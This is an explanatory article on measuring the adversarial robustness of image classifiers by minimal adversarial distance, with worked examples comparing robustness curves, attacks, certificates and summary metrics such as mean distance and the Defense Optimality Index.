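# Minimal adversarial distance: measuring robustness by the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier, and how near attacks come to it

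## What is the minimal adversarial distance?

The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use it to measure how well a model withstands deliberate interference. The idea comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered so slightly that a person notices little or nothing but a model misclassifies them. Szegedy and colleagues first pointed them out in image classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one brightness step out of 255.

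A large enough change to the input will fool almost any classifier, so the distance from the original input to the nearest adversarial example is more informative than whether one exists. The greater this distance, the more visibly an attacker has to change the input to cause an error.

### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier takes an input x and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, which doesn't change their order or the answer. A greyscale image with h rows and w columns of pixels is a list of h × w numbers, and a colour image is a list three times as long. Researchers usually scale the numbers to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and adding it to the image x gives the altered image x + δ.

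To compare perturbations one needs a single number for the size of δ. Four measures dominate the literature:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that change, by however much. (It is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same, but the field treats it as one.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes over all pixels.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels each change a little.
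- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit on it allows every pixel to move, as long as none moves further than the limit.

These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits used in much of this research, turning one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1 under all four measures. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. The second perturbation is a tenth the size of the first in ℓ∞ but 784 times its size in ℓ0, so a reported distance can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. None of the four matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is best.

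### The definition

Let x be an image and y its true class. The minimal adversarial distance is the smallest value of ‖δ‖, the norm of the perturbation, that meets two conditions:

1. the highest-scoring class at x + δ is not y;
2. every number in x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state the problem in this form, where the second condition requires the perturbed input to belong to a set of valid inputs. Without that condition, the smallest perturbation might make a pixel darker than black. Adding it can only lengthen the minimal distance or leave it unchanged.

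By convention, an input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero, because δ = 0 meets both conditions. A model with 80% accuracy therefore has a distance of zero on 20% of its inputs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) instead measure the distance to a change in the predicted class, whether or not that prediction was right, so a misclassified image has a positive distance. The difference can matter a good deal when comparing averages across papers. CaffeNet, one of the networks tested in *DeepFool*, misclassifies 42.6% of its test images, and under the zero convention that share of the distances in its average would be zero.

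Definitions also differ on whether a tie for the highest score counts as an error or a wrong class must score strictly higher. The choice makes practically no difference to the distance, but an attack that lands exactly on the boundary may need a slightly larger perturbation to cross it, so DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation by 2%.

The definition above is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. A targeted version replaces the first condition with the requirement that a particular class t score highest, for example that a 3 be classified as an 8. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all wrong classes, and these can vary widely. On MNIST, with perturbations measured in ℓ2, the best-performing variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.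 These are distances the attack achieved, so the true minimum distances may be lower. Targeting can also help find untargeted errors. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), the target only steers the search, and any misclassification found along the way counts.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the minimal adversarial distance has a formula. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score, w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel, and b is a constant. A positive score means the first class and a negative score means the second. The absolute value of the score is called the margin. To change the predicted class, a perturbation must move the score by at least the margin.

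The question is then how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score. The answer is the dual norm of the weights, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w · z| over all z whose norm is at most 1. A perturbation of size s moves the score by at most s times the dual norm, and a well-chosen one moves it by exactly that much. It follows that

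distance = margin ÷ dual norm of the weights.

The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. With two pixels, weights (3, 4), a score of 2 and no limits on the pixel values, the results are:

| Perturbation measured in | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |
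| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the score by 2. The ℓ2 solution moves the pixels in proportion to their weights. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so the ℓ∞ solution moves both pixels by the same amount. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, so the ℓ1 solution moves only the pixel with the larger weight, where each unit of change lowers the score most.

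Limits on pixel values change these numbers. If the image is (0.5, 0.2), the second pixel can fall by only 0.2 before it reaches black, which lowers the score by 0.8. The first pixel must then fall by 0.4 to lower the score by the remaining 1.2. The perturbation (−0.4, −0.2) is now the smallest in all three norms, and the distances rise to about 0.447 in ℓ2, 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 0.6 in ℓ1. If the image is (0.2, 0.3), with the same weights and margin, turning both pixels black lowers the score by only 1.8, so no valid adversarial example exists and one may call the distance infinite.

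With more than two classes, we apply the formula to each incorrect class, using the correct class's lead over it and the difference between the two classes' weights. The minimal distance is the smallest result. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 with a dual norm of 5 is at distance 0.4, while a class that trails by 3 with a dual norm of 10 is at distance 0.3.

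### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

No such formula exists for a deep network, because the boundary between its classes bends and a single set of weights cannot describe it. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe the minimisation as non-convex and NP-hard. Non-convex means that a search can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. In practice, the result depends on the tool used.

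An attack searches for adversarial examples, and running the classifier on its result shows whether it found one. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the minimal adversarial distance is at most 0.5. The attack distance is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack found, so it is always an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some radius changes the classifier's answer, so this certified radius is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, stress that such a guarantee holds against every method of generating adversarial examples, which includes methods not yet invented. One kind of certificate extends the linear formula. Weng and colleagues show that the dual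 norm of the weights can be replaced with the greatest rate at which the gap between two class scores can change in a region around the input. The margin divided by that rate is a safe radius, provided it stays inside the region. The rate is hard to determine, and certificates often understate the distance. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that the methods that scale best may give loose lower bounds. An input with a small certified radius may therefore be quite robust.

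Finding the exact distance requires a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either proves that no adversarial example lies within a given radius or returns one. Repeating the query at different radii narrows the range that contains the distance. However, Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some queries unresolved.

When the exact distance can't be computed, one can still find upper and lower bounds on it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simple procedure for ℓ∞. It runs an attack at a trial radius, then shrinks the radius if the attack succeeds and enlarges it if the attack fails, repeating until the radius settles. It then runs the same kind of search with a verifier, this time enlarging the radius after each successful proof. If the smallest successful attack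 were at 0.05 and the largest successful proof at 0.02, the minimal adversarial distance would lie between the two.

In that procedure a failed attack guides the next guess, but it cannot raise the lower bound, because an attack searches only a tiny part of the space around an input. It typically starts from one point or a few, follows the gradient (the direction in which a score changes fastest) and stops after a set number of steps, and it can get stuck well short of an adversarial example that exists. The standard example is defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the low success rate had reflected the limits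 of the earlier attacks.

Some evidence suggests that good attacks miss less than this history implies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted a gradient-based attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final values of the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is, clustered tightly with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Agreement among repeated runs of one method cannot rule that out.

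### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Attacks can be grouped by the problem they try to solve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so it minimises distance with the error as a constraint. A fixed-budget attack limits the perturbation's norm to a budget ε and searches for any error within that limit by trying to make the classifier as wrong as possible. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two problems.

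The fixed-budget problem is usually easier to handle, because a program can bring a perturbation back within the budget with simple arithmetic, while the minimum-norm problem requires that the classifier err, which is a highly non-linear condition. But a fixed-budget attack gives less information. It shows only whether it fooled the classifier on each input, and over a test set these results give an estimate of robust accuracy at ε, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. Each new budget requires another run. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input, and the distances over a test set give the accuracy at every budget (the robustness curve). An adversarial example from a fixed-budget attack also gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, but often a poor one, since nothing in the search moves it back towards the original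 image.

Six attacks come up repeatedly in this literature. Four are minimum-norm attacks:

- DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the step that the linear formula prescribes, and repeats until the predicted class changes.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to cause the error, and tunes the weight of the penalty by binary search.
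- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), from Croce and Hein, also works with linear approximations but biases each step towards the original image, so that it tracks the boundary to closer points.
- FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), from Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, enlarges the allowed perturbation while the current point is still correctly classified and shrinks it once the point is adversarial.

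The other two work at a fixed budget:

- PGD (projected gradient descent), which Mądry and colleagues made the usual test of robustness, takes repeated steps that increase the classifier's loss and projects the result back within the budget after each one.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines two self-tuning variants of PGD with FAB and with Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

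## What does a robustness curve show that accuracy at one budget hides?

An input stays correctly classified under every perturbation of size up to ε exactly when its minimal adversarial distance is greater than ε. Robust accuracy at ε, written ρ(ε), is therefore

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with distance greater than ε) ÷ (number of inputs).

The robustness curve is the graph of ρ(ε) against ε. It starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, since misclassified inputs have distance zero. It never rises, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. On a test set of 1,000 images, the curve drops by 0.1 percentage points at the distance of each correctly classified image, so it is steep where many images have similar distances.

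Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed this description in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* because the usual measure depends on the choice of budget and norm, which they call somewhat arbitrary. Their curve at ε is the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε makes the classifier's answer wrong. This equals 1 − ρ(ε), so their curve rises where ρ falls. They also define a margin curve, which is based on the distance to a change in the predicted class and so starts at zero even for an inaccurate model.

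### Computing the curve

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) get the whole curve from one run of a minimum-norm attack. They sort the distances the attack finds and move a threshold through them. Accuracy at each threshold is the share of inputs with larger distances. Because these distances are upper bounds on the true minimums, the curve lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

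AutoAttack works at a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues drew its curve by running it at ten budgets per model and joining the results with straight lines. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a binary search on each input. If the distance lies between 0 and 2, the search first runs the attack at 1, then continues between 0 and 1 if it succeeds or between 1 and 2 if it fails. Ten runs narrow the range to about 0.002. The search relies on the assumption that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. The adversarial example still exists at the larger budget, but the attack may not find it. According to Carlini and colleagues, a success rate that falls as the budget grows is a sign of a flawed attack.

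Measuring accuracy at large budgets can also reveal a failing attack, which an evaluation at one small budget can't do in this way. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 in ℓ∞ is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier assigns that grey image a single class, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy at 0.5 is at most 10%. A measured accuracy of 40% at that budget would show that the attack had failed on many inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise extending the budget until the attack succeeds on every input.

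### Two models with ten inputs each

Suppose that two models classify ten inputs each, with these minimal adversarial distances:

- Model A: 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9
- Model B: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0

Counting the distances above each budget gives the robust accuracy:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
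| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

At ε = 0.5, A leads by 70% to 50%, but at ε = 1, B leads by 40% to 0%. An evaluator who tested only the first budget and one who tested only the second would recommend different models, even if both measured accuracy correctly.

The accuracies at 0.5 also don't show how much accuracy depends on the exact budget. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers A's accuracy by 60 percentage points and leaves B's unchanged. The seven inputs that A still classifies correctly at 0.5 all have distances between 0.6 and 0.9, so a slightly stronger attacker could fool A on most of them. A very small perturbation can flip B's prediction on four inputs, but five others need a perturbation of 0.9 or more. If no attacker can change an input by more than 0.5, A is the better choice because it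 makes fewer errors at that budget.

The curves of linear classifiers can cross in the same way. Göpfert and colleagues draw curves for an example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has the label +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many remaining features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise. One classifier uses only the first feature. Its accuracy is p and every input lies at distance 1 from its boundary in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so its curve is flat up to ε = 1 and then drops to zero. The other classifier averages the remaining features. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so this classifier is accurate, but an attacker can erase the signal by shifting every feature by η. Suppose that p is 70%, η is well below 0.5 and the averaging classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. In ℓ∞, its accuracy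 falls to 50% at ε = η and 1% at ε = 2η, while the first classifier's stays at 70%.

Another of their examples, from Nakkiran, shows that a quoted threshold can be far from the point where a model fails. Every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time, and the classifier sums the features. Its robustness in ℓ∞ is described as low for ε of 1/2 or more. With 10,000 features, however, a typical input is only 0.02 from the boundary by the linear formula. Accuracy is about 98% at ε = 0, 50% at 0.02 and 2% at 0.04, so the model fails at less than a tenth of the stated threshold.

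### Crossing curves in trained networks

Researchers have often tested only one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) surveyed 22 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range.

They then tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, using PGD to estimate distances in ℓ∞. Four of the networks came from methods meant to improve robustness. Adversarial training feeds the network adversarial examples as it learns. Robust-loss training minimises a provable bound on the damage an attacker could do. Maximum-margin regularisation pushes the class boundaries away from the training inputs, and its universal variant does so for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together.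 Subtracting the reported errors from 100% gives these accuracies:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Universal maximum margin | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use. A stronger attack would lower these accuracies, perhaps by different amounts for different networks, so a lead of a few points at 1/255 is less certain than the 19-point gap between robust-loss and adversarial training at 8/255.

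Even if we test several budgets, the ranking of two classifiers can reverse at budgets we didn't test. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, some dataset and pair of classifiers exist for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. Their construction places the inputs on a line, with the first classifier's boundary close to the inputs of one class and the second's close to the inputs of the other. As the budget grows, it reaches inputs near the two boundaries in turn, and the more robust classifier changes each time. Real networks may not alternate like this, but the proof shows that results at a finite list of budgets cannot, in general, guarantee the ranking at other budgets.

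Some curves cross at such large budgets that the crossing may matter little. In tests by Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, TRADES, a training method that gives up some accuracy on clean inputs for robustness, is more robust than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞ but less robust at 0.15. Both networks were trained for a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, so the order reverses only well beyond the training budget. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A lead at 0.15 is therefore a weak reason to choose a model, although the crossing does show that the two curves have different shapes.

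Scionis and colleagues provide evidence from newer models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They took as reference the budgets of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and plotted two pairs of models that swap places only beyond them:

- On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the reference budget is 0.5. AutoAttack leaves 71.1% accuracy for a model that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At larger budgets the model from Maini and colleagues leads.
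- On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the reference budget is 4/255. A model from Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues has 53.9% robust accuracy and one from Chen and colleagues has 45.2%. Here too the order reverses at larger budgets.

They also ranked all the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

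These counts need care because a model can change rank by several places while its relative accuracy hardly changes. At the ℓ2 reference budget, five of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, a spread of 16 images in a test set of 1,000. Only five of the 20 models were trained with ℓ2 perturbations, so a leaderboard of only models trained this way might be steadier. Scionis and colleagues observed no ℓ∞ crossing beyond a reference budget except the ImageNet pair's, so most of the movement in the ImageNet ranking probably comes from budgets below 4/255, where accuracy on unaltered images counts for more. Some comparisons hold at every budget. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the curve of a model from Gowal and colleagues lies above that of the model from Maini and colleagues throughout.

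### Changing the norm

A robustness curve removes the need to choose a budget, but not the need to choose a norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with no limits on pixel values, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the budget axis. This is because the norm affects the linear formula only through the dual norm of the weights, which is the same for every input. With the weights (3, 4) from the earlier example, every ℓ∞ distance is 5/7 of the ℓ2 distance.

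Even so, the robustness curves of two linear classifiers can cross under one norm and not under another, because the ratio between a classifier's distances in the two norms depends on its weights. With weights (1, 0), the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are equal, but with weights (1, 1), the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.71 times the ℓ2 distance. Moving from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ therefore compresses the second classifier's curve and leaves the first's unchanged, which can create or remove a crossing. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

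When the class boundary is curved, changing the norm can change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues use a classifier whose boundary is a parabola and place every input at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it, so the ℓ2 accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a single budget. The inputs' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances vary, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in steps. Someone who saw only the ℓ2 curve would think all the inputs were equally hard to attack.

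Two trained networks can rank in opposite orders at commonly used budgets in different norms. Risse and colleagues compared the universal maximum-margin network with one that combined maximum-margin regularisation and adversarial training for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The universal network was less robust at 2/255 in ℓ∞ but more robust at 0.1 in ℓ2. The sets of curves for the two norms looked broadly alike, so the rankings differed largely because of where the budgets fell relative to the points where the curves crossed.

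### How large a budget makes sense

A lead on the curve matters only at perturbation sizes that a classifier could reasonably withstand. To find a scale for these sizes, Risse and colleagues measured the inter-class distance, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, in six datasets. If two such images are a distance D apart, no classifier can be robust on both at a budget of D/2 or more, because a perturbation of size D/2 can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and the classifier can give that image only one label.

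In ℓ∞, the smallest distance found between images of different classes was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a dataset of German traffic signs. No classifier can be robust on both images of the closest pair once the budget reaches half that distance, which is 0.44 for MNIST, about 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for the traffic signs. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore far above the limit for the traffic signs. These limits come from the closest pairs, so a budget just above them forces only a few errors. The order of the datasets also depends on the norm. MNIST has a larger smallest distance than CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ but a much smaller one in ℓ1 (19 against 131), partly because its images contain fewer pixel values.

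### The case for a fixed budget

The strongest reason to report accuracy at one budget comes from security. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do, including the budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example at 1.4 refutes the claim, but one at 3 does not. When something outside the benchmark limits the attacker, accuracy at that limit directly measures the robustness needed in practice.

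A fixed budget also favors models trained for it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares an ordinary model with two models adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The ordinary model collapses under PGD, the 0.1 model is moderately robust, and the 0.2 model remains substantially robust at higher budgets. The paper describes robustness as highly budget-specific. On this view, marking down the 0.1 model for failing at 0.2 is unfair because it wasn't trained for that budget.

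Leaderboards use one budget for a simpler reason, which is that sorting models requires a single number for each. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Each entry lists accuracy on unaltered images beside robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and another column gives a lower figure if any other attack has found one. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), researchers most often report the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues (2026) still describe the leaderboards as giving robust accuracy at fixed budgets in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Using one budget per model also takes less computation, since a curve from AutoAttack requires several runs.

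A robustness curve includes the accuracy at the stated budget, so publishing it takes nothing away from a security claim. A defender can mark that budget on the curve, and readers can also see the accuracy at smaller and larger budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend both a precise threat model and a curve of accuracy against budget. The finding that robustness is budget-specific also supports publishing the curve, because it means that accuracy at the training budget is a poor guide to accuracy at other budgets.

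The choice of 8/255 as the budget is also hard to justify. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the customary values. Croce and colleagues do give a criterion, that perturbations within the budget should not change an image's true class. This sets an upper limit but does not favour 8/255 over 4/255 or 12/255. On CIFAR-10, conflicts between neighbouring images begin only at about 34/255.

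A customary budget can also influence how people build models, because a training method can score well by moving the class boundary just past that budget, as with model A in the ten-input example. Risse and colleagues found a possible case on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where the curves of two networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. They call this a possible sign of overfitting to the budget. A bend in two curves is not enough to establish overfitting, but a test at 0.1 alone could not have revealed the bend.

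Models are harder to rank by their robustness curves than by a single number. When one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, the order is clear. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight each budget gets. A ranking can use a single budget or average over a range, as the Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues does.

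## Which single numbers can stand for the whole curve?

Several single numbers can summarize a robustness curve. They all use the same list of distances but give more weight to different parts of the curve. Models A and B from the ten-input example are a good test because A is more robust at most small budgets and B is more robust at large ones.

### The median and other percentiles

The median distance is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. With an even number of inputs, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle distances. These are 0.6 and 0.7 for A and 0.4 and 0.9 for B, so both medians are 0.65. Yet the two curves agree only at budgets below 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.7. At every other budget up to 2, one model is more accurate, by as much as 40 percentage points.

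The median doesn't depend on how far the other distances lie from the middle. If the distance for B's most robust input rose from 2 to 20, the median would stay at 0.65. This can be an advantage, because an attack that badly overshoots on a few robust inputs doesn't affect the median. But B's median is unstable, because no input has a distance between 0.4 and 0.9 and adding a single input can move the median to either of those values.

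Other percentiles mark the budgets at which accuracy falls to other levels. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose choosing a tolerable failure rate, such as 5%, and reporting the largest budget at which no more than that share of the correctly classified inputs fails. They argue that practitioners already set acceptable error rates, whereas choosing a perturbation size requires expertise in verification. That seems right, but the choice of failure rate can still decide which classifier ranks higher. A keeps its accuracy above 55% up to a budget of 0.6, and B only up to 0.4. For 45%, the budgets are 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B.

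The same thing happens with trained networks. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a verifier to measure ℓ∞ distances on small MNIST networks. On training images, one network had the highest median distance and another had the highest minimum. Their mean distances were 0.073 and 0.042. At a budget of 0.012, the first network had 93% accuracy and the second had 100%, but at 0.04 the first had 66% and the second had 49%. Kielhöfer and colleagues found the two equally robust at a failure rate of 5%. A 5% margin suits someone who can accept few failures, but it doesn't describe the other 95% of inputs.

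### The mean is the area under the curve

The mean distances are 0.56 for A and 0.84 for B. They equal the areas under the two robustness curves, and the proof is short. An input with distance d stays correctly classified at every budget below d and fails from d onwards. Its own curve therefore has height 1 from 0 to d and height 0 afterwards, which gives an area of d. The model's curve is the average of these single-input curves, so its area is the average of the distances:

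∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

Here N is the number of inputs, dᵢ is the distance of input i, and 1[dᵢ > ε] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

The mean thus counts accuracy equally at every budget. The area under B's curve is 0.07 smaller than A's below a budget of 0.7 and 0.35 larger above it. If perturbations above 0.7 made the images unrecognisable, B's higher mean would come entirely from budgets that don't matter. Kielhöfer and colleagues also object that the mean can be a poor guide to individual inputs when the distances vary widely or include outliers. A single input with no valid adversarial example makes the mean infinite.

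Measuring the area only up to a maximum budget E prevents this. That area equals the mean distance when every distance above E is counted as E. The ranking still depends on the choice of budget, since A leads by 0.40 to 0.35 with E = 0.5, but B leads by 0.59 to 0.56 with E = 1.

Another variant is adversarial severity, which Kielhöfer and colleagues attribute to Bastani and colleagues. It averages only the distances below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 and the misclassified inputs excluded, it is 0.25 for both models, although two of A's inputs and four of B's lie below the cut-off. It therefore needs to be reported with the number of inputs below the cut-off.

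### Baselines and thresholds

Some measures leave out the part of the curve where the model is no longer useful. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, compare three of them:

- ARA takes the area between the model's curve and the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes.
- ROBY sets a minimum accuracy and a largest plausible perturbation, and reports the share of that range in which the model stays above the minimum. For a curve that never rises, this is a percentile divided by a constant.
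- Expected viable performance (EVP), their own proposal, is the area under the curve up to the budget at which accuracy drops below a minimum. Unlike ROBY, it gives credit for accuracy above the minimum, and it needs no largest perturbation.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mean distance (full area) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Area up to ε = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
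| ARA, ten classes | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Budget at which accuracy drops below 55% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Budget at which accuracy drops below 45% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| EVP, minimum accuracy 55% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| EVP, minimum accuracy 45% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

McCoppin and colleagues argue that differences below the minimum accuracy are irrelevant because nobody would use a model that inaccurate. In their CIFAR-10 tests with a minimum of 70%, a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 had a higher EVP than networks trained for larger budgets. Training for larger budgets lowered accuracy at small budgets, and most of its gains came where accuracy was below 70%. The same trade would raise ARA.

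EVP works well when the application determines the minimum accuracy. A postal service might know, for example, that a handwriting reader with an error rate above 5% costs more than it saves. Without such a figure, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default that depends on the number of classes: 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000. Few applications could use a model with 1.7% accuracy, and a minimum this low excludes so little of the curve that EVP on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is close to the full area.

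### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues (2026) propose a score that compares a model's area with the best that a set of models achieves. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the counterpart for models of the Attack Optimality Index, which scores attacks. For one norm and one dataset, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the same ensemble of attacks on every model and record the smallest distance found for each input.
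2. For each input, take the largest of these distances over all the models.
3. Draw the robustness curve of these largest distances, called the defense frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each input as the best real model.
4. Divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the frontier.

A score of 1, or 100%, means that no other model in the set beats this one on any input.

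Suppose A and B are the only models in the set and their distances are listed in the same order of inputs. The frontier, which takes the larger of the two distances on each input, is then 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, with a mean of 0.91. A scores 0.56/0.91, or 62%, and B scores 92%. If B's distances came in the reverse order, so that B was robust on the inputs where A is fragile, the frontier's mean would rise to 1.13 and the scores would fall to 50% and 74%, even though neither model's curve would have changed.

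The areas in step 4 run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and no model in the set has a larger distance than that. Each area therefore covers the whole curve and equals a mean distance. The DOI is then the model's mean attack distance divided by the frontier's, so ranking models by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. The index has the strengths and weaknesses of the mean, including its equal weighting of all budgets.

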